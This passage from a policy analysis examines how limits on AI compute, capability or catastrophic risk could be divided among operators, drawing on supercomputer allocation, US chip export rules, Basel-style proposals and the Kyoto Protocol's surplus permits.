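For AI developers, that would prevent the largest company from outbidding everyone. But a credit is worth something only to a lender that expects to run short later. A company whose business is shrinking would have little use for a better place in the queue and might leave its quota idle, whereas cash would give it a reason to lend. SpaceX took money for its Colossus 1 data centre rather than a promise of Anthropic's compute the next year. Credits also suit a fixed group that keeps dividing the same resource, since a new developer would have none unless somebody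 gave it a starting balance.

### Hours on public supercomputers

Public supercomputer centres divide machine time among researchers who mostly work for different institutions, so no single employer can tell them to share. But the funder that owns or pays for the machine can set rules for unused hours.

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves scientists funded by the US Department of Energy, awards computing hours for a year at a time, and unused hours lapse when the year ends. During the year, NERSC also takes hours from projects that have fallen behind in using them and makes those hours available to others. If every project saved its hours for the last month, the machine would be idle in spring and overbooked in winter. A project that has used up its hours can often keep running at the lowest priority, using time that nobody else wants.

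Running jobs in the gaps takes almost nothing from the other projects, because idle supercomputer hours can't be saved for later. An AI regulator could copy this rule only if it wanted operators to use the whole limit. Recalling unused quota early is closer to the rules discussed for AI quotas, and encourages the same pointless computation.

ACCESS, a programme that connects researchers to machines at several American universities, gives projects credits to exchange for time on a particular system. A project can exchange unused time back into credits if another system suits it better. The exchange rates differ because an hour is worth more on some machines than on others. A permit system for AI would need such rates if it covered several types of chip, and H100-equivalents are a rough version of them.

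The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has to divide computing time among countries as well as projects. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, about half of the computing time goes to the joint undertaking, which awards it to researchers across Europe. The countries that helped pay for the machine divide the rest according to their contributions. Dividing it by contribution avoids an argument over population or need, but favours countries that could afford to contribute.

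A centre with a long queue can keep its machine full even if some projects lose hours they wanted and others use theirs for work of little value, so high utilisation would not prove that these rules match hours to need. A better test would be how many hours projects lost while they still had work to run. A poor division also does less harm among researchers than it would among AI companies, because researchers compete for grants and credit but seldom for customers.

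### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls divide chips among countries and companies that are often rivals, though the government imposing the limit is usually a rival itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule placed 18 close allies of the United States in a first tier with easy access to chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained under strict controls, and most of the rest of the world fell in between.

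The national quotas applied to this middle tier and covered the years 2025 to 2027, but there were several ways to buy chips without drawing on them:

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without special status, together | 790 million TPP for the country over three years | 50,000 |
| A buyer placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
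| A company with "national" approval | A separate allowance for each country | 320,000 over two years |
| A company with "universal" approval | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one such country | Depends on the company |

The White House presented the small-order exemption as help for universities, hospitals and others that pose little risk. The exemption also made the national quota a much weaker limit. Ten unrelated buyers in one country that each bought the maximum for three years would together have received 51,000 H100s, more than the country's quota, and none would have counted toward it. One company with national approval could have bought over six times the quota. The quota would mainly have restricted buyers that lacked approval and whose orders were too large for the exemption.

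The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have limited where companies with "universal" approval put their AI compute. This approval was for companies, such as the large American cloud providers, based in the United States or a close ally. They could have put no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States.

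An American company with compute equivalent to 2 million H100s could therefore have placed up to 500,000 (25%) in the middle tier, with no more than 140,000 (7%) in any one country, and had to keep at least a million at home. Within those limits, it could choose the countries freely. If it needed fewer chips in Brazil than planned, it could put the rest in India, provided India's share did not exceed 7%. A company already at 7% in India could add 10,000 H100s there only by adding about 133,000 elsewhere.

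These limits combined a pool with a maximum for each member, as the treaty on conventional forces did for tanks, but each pool belonged to one company. The national quotas were not pooled. A country that wanted only 10,000 H100s could not pass the other 40,000 in its quota to a country that wanted 90,000. A country could double its quota through an agreement with Washington, but that depended on the country's security policy, not on how many chips anyone needed.

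The Bureau of Industry and Security set up a dashboard for the country allocations, presumably to show exporters how much of each remained. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so the dashboard never had any actual quota use to show. Nobody can tell from the rule how much quota would have gone unused, whether countries would have traded quota if allowed, or how many buyers would have split their orders.

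### Chip sales to China and the Gulf

A simpler condition, which is in force, caps H200 sales to China at half of American sales. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter calculates American sales by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) shipped to American customers for use in the United States, from the product's first commercial shipment there to the date of the licence application.

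Because the count is cumulative, unused quota doesn't expire. Suppose American customers have received a million units of a chip by January, so the limit is 500,000, and exporters ship 200,000 to China. By July the American total is 1.2 million and the limit is 600,000. Exporters can then ship another 400,000, including the 300,000 left over from January. Once American customers switch to newer chips, the limit for the old chip stops growing.

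The condition doesn't divide the total among Chinese customers. Sellers can offer their chips to any buyer, so chips that one buyer doesn't want can go to another. However, a single rich company could buy most of them. The government would have to prevent that through individual licences, which it reviews case by case and may refuse even when the total is well below half.

Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Chinese buyers therefore face a cap and are also served after American buyers. In a severe shortage they might get almost nothing, and the unused part of the cap would then be a poor measure of their demand.

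The January 2026 rule sets no volume for each customer, but approvals for the Gulf have set one. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Equal allowances are easy to announce and to defend to both governments, but if one company's data centre is late, the allowance itself does not let the other company use its chips.

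Sellers can impose limits too. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. If that is the whole test, a provider with $100 million of other revenue could take about $96 million from Chinese customers, and more if it found more customers elsewhere. The rule therefore doesn't cap the total compute that Chinese companies can rent.

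### Counting rented compute

The rented-compute rule of November 2026 is meant to count use as well as chip deliveries. Suppliers need a licence once a data centre abroad rents out more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese customers.

Whether the rule adds customers together can decide whether a data centre needs a licence. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 300 H100s to each of four Chinese companies. Each company is far below the threshold, but the combined 1,200 H100s would require a licence. Katten describes the trigger as compute for "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses both forms. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027 and could settle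 the question.

If Chinese tenants' chips are counted together and the data centre can't get a licence, the threshold becomes a small limit that all those tenants share, so each H100 one of them rents leaves one fewer for the others. The data centre's owner would then be dividing a limit among rivals, much as a university divides a cluster among departments, and would have a commercial reason to rent any unused share to another tenant. If each tenant's chips are counted separately, the tenants have no shared limit to divide.

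The rule measures how much computing capacity a customer can reach, not how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the threshold and can use 36,400 chip-weeks. A company that needs 3,000 for one week crosses it, though it uses less than a tenth as many chip-weeks. The rule makes sense if the worry is a large training cluster, but it would be a very inaccurate way to count total compute, and it would push companies from short bursts towards steady use.

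Capacity also counts when a customer reaches it through an intermediary. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can later apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts renting them to restricted customers. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership. A system that counted rented compute against the customer's quota would need much the same records, so the record-keeping requirement is probably the most reusable part of the rule.

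The rule exempts compute used for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products to show. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If ByteDance could classify most of its work as recommendations, much of the largest known block of rented compute would be exempt. The scheduler in a shared cluster can detect which program is running, but an official in Washington has to rely on what the tenant and landlord report.

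ChinaTalk reads the rule as also excluding data centres inside the United States for now, but expects the government to clarify this. The rule counts data centres together only if they are linked, so Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate their restricted customers' compute. Operators may therefore respond to this way of counting by rearranging their networks, just as claimants under an equal-shares rule would split into several companies.

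The rule took effect only on 19 November 2026, so estimates of its effects come from models. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third (roughly 1.2 million H100s) of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. In its model, every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops delays China's growth in frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative, and about half the spread in its results comes from uncertainty over how much compute the rule will reach.

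Even a fully enforced rule might not reduce the world's use of compute. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Oracle can rent those chips to another customer, and no rule requires that customer to hold a quota for the compute it uses.

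## Can a limit on capability or risk be divided as compute can?

Most of these proposals are meant to limit how capable AI becomes or how much danger it creates, and they use compute as a stand-in. A regulator could try to limit capability directly, as OpenAI suggests, or risk, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. It could divide such a limit among operators only if their separate amounts of capability or risk add up to a total.

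### Why capability does not add up

Two operators that each use 300 units of compute have used 600 together. But two models that each score 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, are not equivalent to one model that scores 300. Ten copies of a model can answer ten times as many questions in an hour as one copy can. They may also solve somewhat harder problems by making repeated attempts and checking each other's work, but that doesn't make them equivalent to a model ten times as capable.

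Nobody can split one model's score into shares either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They estimate each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D from its scores:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. C and D affect the score only through their difference, C − D, so adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves them unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the data don't determine either.

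A quota of "half of GPT-5" would set very different limits depending on the scale chosen. Ho and colleagues originally gave GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. On the ECI, Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the original scale and 19% above it on the ECI. Half of GPT-5's original score is 1.33, close to the score of the old model Claude 2.0. Half of its ECI score is 75, which converts to about −0.5 on the original scale, far below Claude 2.0.

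Gaps between models' scores are safer to compare than ratios, because changing the zero or the unit doesn't alter the relative size of the gaps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the gaps depend on assuming that σ has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores can only rank the models. A regulator could still set a ceiling by requiring models to rank below a reference model, but it would have no quantity to divide among operators.

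### Ceilings on models, and limits on running them

A rule that no company may build a model above an ECI of 155 would work like a ceiling on training runs. Every company may build models up to that score, so a company whose best model scores 140 does not have 15 spare points to transfer.

Enforcing the ceiling would require measuring capability precisely. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans about six months of improvement at the frontier, at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues measured. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results for other models, and a highly specialised model may score low overall while being very capable in its own field. A model built to design pathogens might therefore stay under a general ceiling. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month delay before companies use a new model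 for AI research avoids much of this difficulty, because an auditor needs to check only the date training finished.

Some ceilings apply to the harm a model could do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that no system may raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It considers such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to use. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let the US government block the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Each model would face this test separately, so one company's safe release would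 not raise the limit for its competitors.

A government could instead limit the total compute that companies use to run models that score above, say, 150 on the ECI. It could divide that total into quotas, and operators could lend any quota they didn't need, as under any other limit on compute. Plan A's cap on consumer AI services that keep no records is a limit of this kind.

Such a limit restrains the number of copies and the time they spend working, but not how capable each copy is. It also leaves operators two ways to get more from their chips:

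- They can give each question more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra compute during use can improve a system's outputs, so an operator could answer fewer questions better.
- They can train for longer to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model roughly tenfold.

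A regulator would therefore need to limit training as well and know which model each chip was running. It would also have to accept that a model just below the threshold could run on any number of chips.

### The arithmetic of a risk budget

Probabilities of catastrophe combine across companies, so a regulator could in principle divide a total among them. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. As worded, the rule sets a ceiling for each company, so the total risk allowed grows with the number of companies.

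If n companies each create a risk p every month, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe over m months is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × m)

For five companies, this gives:

| Rule | Limit for each company per month | Sector's risk per month | Sector's risk over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month for each company | 1% | 4.9% | 45% |
| 1% a month for the sector | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |
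| 1% a year for the sector | 0.017% | 0.084% | 1% |

These are the risks if every company is at its limit all year. With ten companies, the first rule would allow a 70% chance of catastrophe over the year. A company could also double its allowance by splitting in two. Under a sector total, a newcomer would have to get its share from the existing companies.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* discusses a much stricter standard, under which a company might have to keep the total existential risk it creates below 0.25% over its lifetime. A company creating risk at 1% a month would reach that limit in about a week.

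Companies could trade shares of a limit on the sector's total risk. Suppose each of five companies may create a risk of 0.2% a month, and one needs only 0.05%. If it sells the remaining 0.15 percentage points, the buyer may go up to 0.35% and the sector's total stays at about 1%. Adding probabilities is slightly inaccurate, but a regulator could make the total exact by adding −ln(1 − p) for each company instead of p.

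A risk budget would also reward some choices that a compute quota discourages. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies under a risk limit would have a reason to agree on AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company that switched to such an algorithm under a compute quota would need ten times as much quota for the same work, whereas under a risk budget the switch would free some of its risk budget for other projects.

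Estimating the risk is much harder than dividing it. A company with a true risk of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a company at 0.2% has a 98% chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence of which company is safer, and a regulator can't wait for an existential catastrophe to get better data. It has to rely on the judgement of assessors, who would be under pressure if permits were weighted by risk.

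Trading would make errors in these estimates more harmful. Suppose D and E each have a true risk of 0.4% a month, but assessors put D's at 0.1% and E's at 0.4%. D needs only a quarter as much quota for the same work, so it can outbid E. If D then expands until its assessed risk is 0.4%, its true risk is about 1.6%. Quota would tend to move to the companies whose risk the assessors had most underestimated. Until estimates improve a great deal, a market in risk would be less safe than a ceiling on each company set low enough to keep the sector's total tolerable.

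### When companies fail for the same reason

The 45% figure assumes the companies' risks are independent. The risks might instead share a cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all the companies use. In the table, each company's own risk stays at 1% a month.

| Source of each company's risk | At least one catastrophe in a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 4.9% | 45% |
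| Half from one shared cause | 3.0% | 30% |
| Entirely from one shared cause | 1.0% | 11% |

A shared cause lowers the total here because one event would count as a catastrophe for several companies at once. That reduction is real for an existential catastrophe, where one failure is enough. For smaller disasters, it matters how many companies fail together. If every hospital's AI supplier goes down in the same week, the hospitals can't switch to another one. The chance that all five companies fail in a given month is one in ten billion if the causes are separate, but about one in 200 if half the risk comes from a shared cause.

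Shared causes also make quotas hard to assign. Suppose all five companies use the same software tool, and a flaw in it creates a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each month, whether one company uses it or all five do. The sector is within a budget of 1%, but each company, assessed alone, exceeds its share of 0.2%. Adding up the five assessments would count the flaw five times. If four companies stop using the tool, the risk stays at 0.5% until the fifth stops too. It would make more sense to count the flaw once against the sector's budget and require every company to fix it than to trade shares of it.

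Separate assessments can also underestimate the total risk. One company may cut its testing short because a rival is about to release a model, or someone may steal one company's model and combine it with another's. An assessor who studies each company in isolation would miss these dangers.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

Bank regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they checked banks individually and paid too little attention to risks the banks shared. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes adapting Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the crisis, to models that AI companies use internally. Basel III requires banks with riskier assets to fund themselves with more of their owners' money, and the proposal would similarly require stronger safeguards from AI companies with riskier models.

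The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous model in the sector, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, for a product of 3.15 × 10^25. Its developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach 0.25. The regulator uses these upper figures, so a company that reveals less faces tougher rules. In this case the product rises to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the strictest tier, above 5 × 10^25.

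Mehta adds two measures of how far people can trust the model. In the example, testers have spent 1,680 hours looking for dangerous behaviour, but these count as only 588 of the required 1,000 once weighted for the testers' independence and access. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. Its developer would have to isolate it further from the network, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators had examined it.

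ECAR is measured in FLOP, so a regulator could add it up across companies. Mehta would track the sector's total and tighten safeguards if it rose quickly, but the proposal sets no maximum for the total and gives nobody a share. Turning it into a quota would create a strange incentive, because autonomy and reach are scored relative to the leader. If a competitor deployed an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's autonomy could fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although nothing about it had changed. Every other company would then have spare quota just when the sector had become more dangerous. A fixed scale would avoid this, but someone would have to define it.

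The search for shared causes may be the more useful part for a risk budget. A central body would look for companies that rely on the same model designs, training data, cloud providers, tests or outside tools. It would raise an alarm if, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on models from two companies.

No one has tested any of this empirically. The paper contains no experiments, its thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta acknowledges that measurements of the links between AI companies don't yet exist. Banks had been reporting for decades when regulators began to measure such links, and they still gamed their risk estimates by choosing favourable assumptions. Mehta adds that capability "is not a conserved balance-sheet quantity", so auditors have no accounts that must balance. He suggests a pilot at one company and exercises that simulate attacks and accidents, to see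 whether the system leads to faster responses. Until then, regulators could trust the numbers more than the evidence supports.

### How better algorithms loosen a compute limit

Compute remains the easiest of these quantities to divide, but developers need less of it each year to reach a given capability because they find better algorithms and training data. If efficiency triples every year, 900 units of compute will achieve in one year what 2,700 units achieve today, and in two years what 8,100 achieve today. To hold achievable capability constant, a regulator would have to cut a limit of 900 units to 300 after one year and 100 after two.

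Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses results from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023. It also uses an estimate based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given capability score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the least compute anyone had used to match a level of capability.

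| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Work done by 900 units after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | 2,400 |
| Running open models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 2,900 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2–6× | 1,800–5,400 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 5,400 |
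| MIRI | About 60× | Not comparable | 54,000 |

MIRI's figure describes how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. They can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers. A LessWrong comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls that estimate too high but considers 3× too low for catching up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could move an estimate by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

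All these figures come from years when developers were also greatly increasing their use of compute, and a binding limit might slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute at larger scales. These were the switch to the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an accounting for 2012 to 2023 in which only a 2.6-fold gain didn't depend on scale. That is about 9% a year. At that rate, 900 units would do the work of only 980 after a year.

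A regulator that cut its limit by two-thirds every year could therefore be far too lenient or far too strict. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the effective work allowed would double each year. If efficiency rose by 9% a year, the limit would allow 64% less effective work after the first year. Basing each cut on measured progress would be better than fixing a schedule in advance, though the measurements would arrive late and operators would find it harder to plan.

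Lowering the limit doesn't restrict computers that fall outside it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. A training run of 10^24 FLOP now takes about three months on 320 H100s. If training efficiency tripled every year, then five years from now a single H100 could train an equally capable model in about four months. It would take longer if efficiency improved less for small training runs, as the evidence on scale suggests it does.

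### Who gains from a fixed quota

Equal quotas of compute don't give operators equal capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, because of differences in their own techniques, one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another for the same result. Without a limit, a less efficient developer can partly compensate by buying more chips, and the paper finds that extra compute has driven most progress at the frontier. A fixed quota removes that option, so the developers with the best techniques benefit and have more reason to keep them secret.

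Operators with large quotas also have an advantage, because they benefit most from techniques that work better at scale and have the compute to discover more of them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The capability gap between operators with 60 and 600 units might therefore widen even if their quotas never changed. Publishing research, as Plan A would require, would help the smaller operator catch up, but that operator might still lack the compute to use the best methods fully.

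Efficiency gains also change who has quota to spare. In the example from the first section, operator C needs 120 of its 300 units. If C only wants to keep serving the same customers equally well, a threefold efficiency gain cuts its need to 40 units and leaves 260 idle instead of 180. Operator A might respond to the same gain by attempting more ambitious research, and want 600 units instead of 450. Before the gain, A was 150 units short, so it could have used only 150 of C's 180 idle units. Afterwards it would be 300 short and could use all 260. If B uses its full 300 throughout, stranded quota rises from 150 units to 260, even though the regulator has not changed the limit or anyone's share.

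## Is unused quota a loss or a safety margin?

Whether a regulator should help operators use each other's idle quota depends on how it sees the gap between the limit and actual use. In the 900-unit example, fixed quotas hold use to 720 units and prevent operator A from using another 150 that it wanted.

A regulator that has accepted 900 units has also accepted 870. Stopping at 720 therefore gives up whatever A would have done with the other 150, without avoiding any risk the regulator thought worth avoiding. The lost benefits could be large. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the things a slowdown could delay. The division also makes A bear the whole shortage because its demand grew, and that growth is not evidence that its work is more dangerous than anyone else's.

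Unused quota can be a safety margin, because a limit is a maximum and not a target. Pooling would raise use from 720 units to 870, or 21%, and the extra computation carries some risk even if it is legal. The regulator may also have set the limit too high. Pistillo and colleagues warn that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not seen in existing ones, so experience with today's models is a weak guide to how much computation is safe. Postponing A's work to a later quarter is reversible in a way that a catastrophe is not.

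### The same use under a lower limit

The argument for treating unused quota as a safety margin is that operators use 720 units instead of 870. This is an argument for less computation, which a regulator could also get by lowering the limit to 720 and letting operators share it.

To see what sharing adds, suppose each operator's first unit is worth 10 and the value of further units falls steadily to zero at the amount it wants:

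| | A uses | B uses | C uses | Total use | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas of 300 | 300 | 300 | 120 | 720 | 4,100 |
| Shared limit of 720 | 372 | 248 | 99 | 720 | 4,221 |
| Shared limit of 900 | 450 | 300 | 120 | 870 | 4,350 |

With the limit at 900, pooling adds 250 in value. Nearly half of that, 121, requires no extra computation, because B and C give up units worth little to them and A gets more value from them.

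A lower shared limit also provides a more reliable safety margin than unused quota. If C wants its full 300 units next quarter, total use under fixed quotas rises to 900 and the margin disappears, but a shared limit of 720 would still prevent use from exceeding 720. The nine operators with uncertain demand also have fixed quotas totaling 900, and they use 792 units on average. A shared limit of about 798 would give the same average use while preventing the rise to 900 that fixed quotas allow in a quarter when every operator has high demand.

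The cautious side can fairly reply that it may be unable to get a lower limit. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin describes the obstacles in the United States after the 2026 elections. A strong AI bill would need 60 Senate votes, which he thinks is probably possible. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern, unless supporters weaken the rules until they do little. Someone who thinks 900 is too high, and can't change it, may reasonably oppose any rule that helps operators reach it.

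That position is weaker when the total and the rules on transfers are both still under negotiation. If the regulator offered A, B and C transferable quotas of 300, 300 and 120, all three could do at least as well that quarter as with fixed quotas of 300 each, and A could buy about 72 units from the others. The right to trade might therefore persuade operators to accept a lower total, though C could still object to losing 180 units that it might need later.

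Opposing pooling may not work for long either. If C's demand grew fourfold a year, C would need its whole quota in about eight months.

### The surplus permits of the Kyoto Protocol

Governments have had this argument over the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set greenhouse gas limits for 38 developed and formerly communist countries. Each country received a permit for every tonne it was allowed to emit from 2008 to 2012, and it could sell the permits it didn't need. Most of the limits were based on 1990 emissions, but emissions in Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe had fallen steeply before the negotiators met. Critics used the term "hot air" for the permits these countries received for pollution that had already stopped.

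*Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) puts the unused permits at over 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion in Russia, 2.6 billion in Ukraine and 0.8 billion in Poland. For comparison, the UN climate secretariat's *Analysis of quantitative implications of options for addressing the surplus and carry-over* (UNFCCC, 2012) estimated that countries' pledges would create 50 to 53 billion tonnes of permits for the following eight years.

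Little of this was stranded quota, because hardly anyone wanted more permits. Countries were free to trade them, but the price fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012) in the campaigners' newsletter ECO. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully had emitted more than their own limits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, and hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of that.

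The treaty also let countries save unused permits for the next period, 2013 to 2020, so a surplus that nobody wanted in the first period could have allowed extra emissions in the second. Kollmuss writes that if countries had used all 13 billion tonnes, those with targets could have met them without further cuts until well beyond 2020.

*Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman, 2005) examines whether selling such permits is an environmental problem, and distinguishes a formal from an informal interpretation of environmental effectiveness. A sale does no harm in the formal sense if total emissions stay within the limits that countries agreed, but it does harm in the informal sense if emissions end up higher than they would have been otherwise. The same distinction separates the two views of idle AI quota. *Hot Air for Sale*, an economic study of Russia's options, illustrates the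 informal view. It found that Europe could save a lot by trading outside the EU, but that part of the gain would come from drawing more hot air into use.

#### What it cost to remove the surplus

Removing the surplus risked losing the countries that held it. The protocol could take effect only if it covered 55% of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia's 17.4%. *Too hot to handle?*, a later study by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, concluded that leaving the surplus alone would endanger any future agreement, and that cancelling it against Russia's will was viable but might make Russia leave.

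Researchers disagreed about whether keeping a reluctant country in the Kyoto Protocol was worth the extra emissions. *Hot air in Kyoto, cold air in The Hague* argued that Europe should accept American demands for freer trade, including in hot air (surplus quota), because losing the United States would add far more emissions than Europe's proposed restrictions would save. Berk and den Elzen (2004), in *What if the Russians don't ratify?*, found that some arrangements without Russian ratification might do more for the climate, because they would avoid Russia's surplus. The answer depends on how much a country would emit if it left and how much hot air it would sell if it stayed.

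In Doha in December 2012, governments let countries keep their saved permits but restricted their use. A country could use its own saved permits if its emissions exceeded its new quota, and could buy saved permits from others only up to 2% of its first-period quota. Russia, which took no target for the second period, could not sell its saved permits to countries that had targets.

Another rule cancelled any part of a country's new quota that exceeded its average emissions from 2008 to 2010. Ukraine's target would have given it 706 million tonnes a year, but its emissions had averaged 390 million, so it would lose 2.5 billion tonnes over eight years. Kollmuss reports that the rule would cancel 3.6 billion tonnes in total and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine had called its permits "legitimately acquired sovereign property", and after the decision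 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan indicated that they might not ratify the new period.

The European Union lost no quota because it applied the rule to its members jointly. Low quotas in some countries offset generous ones in others, so there was no excess to cancel. If the rule had been applied to each member separately, it would have cancelled over 2.7 billion tonnes.

The Doha rule lowered the limit, which the cautious side should prefer, but it also led some participants to threaten to leave, as predicted. An AI regulator could avoid part of this conflict by stating, before it issues any quota, that unused units expire or that it may cancel them without compensation. Holders would have a weaker claim to units received on those terms.

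### When one operator buys the spare units

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but a unit of compute may be more dangerous in a large training run than in a small one. If so, a lower shared limit doesn't fully answer the argument for caution. Under a shared limit of 720, A could buy enough quota to use 450 units, leaving 270 for B and C. Total use would be the same as with fixed quotas, but A would have 50% more compute than its fixed quota allowed.

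How much that matters depends on how much capability the extra compute adds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, so 50% more compute produces a modest advance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a 50% increase equals about three and a half months of growth. An operator that bought the whole 900-unit limit would have three times its original quota, which equals about nine and a half months of growth. Both estimates assume that the operator's largest run grows in proportion to its quota. But if A put all 150 extra units into a run that would otherwise have used 100, that run would be two and a half times as large.

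#### Holding limits

A regulator can set a holding limit, which is the most quota any one operator may have after all transfers. The treaty that capped tanks in Europe had such a limit for each country. The Doha limit of 2% differed slightly because it capped what a country could buy rather than what it held.

With the same assumed values as before and an aggregate limit of 900, a holding limit has these costs:

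| Holding limit | A uses | Total use | Stranded quota | Value gained from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 720 | 150 | 0 |
| 350 | 350 | 770 | 100 | 139 |
| 400 | 400 | 820 | 50 | 222 |
| 450 | 450 | 870 | 0 | 250 |

A holding limit of 400 leaves 50 units unused but keeps 89% of the value, because A's last units are worth the least to it. If A needed all 450 for one indivisible training run, much more of the value could be lost. The limit would also reduce a dominant buyer's power over prices.

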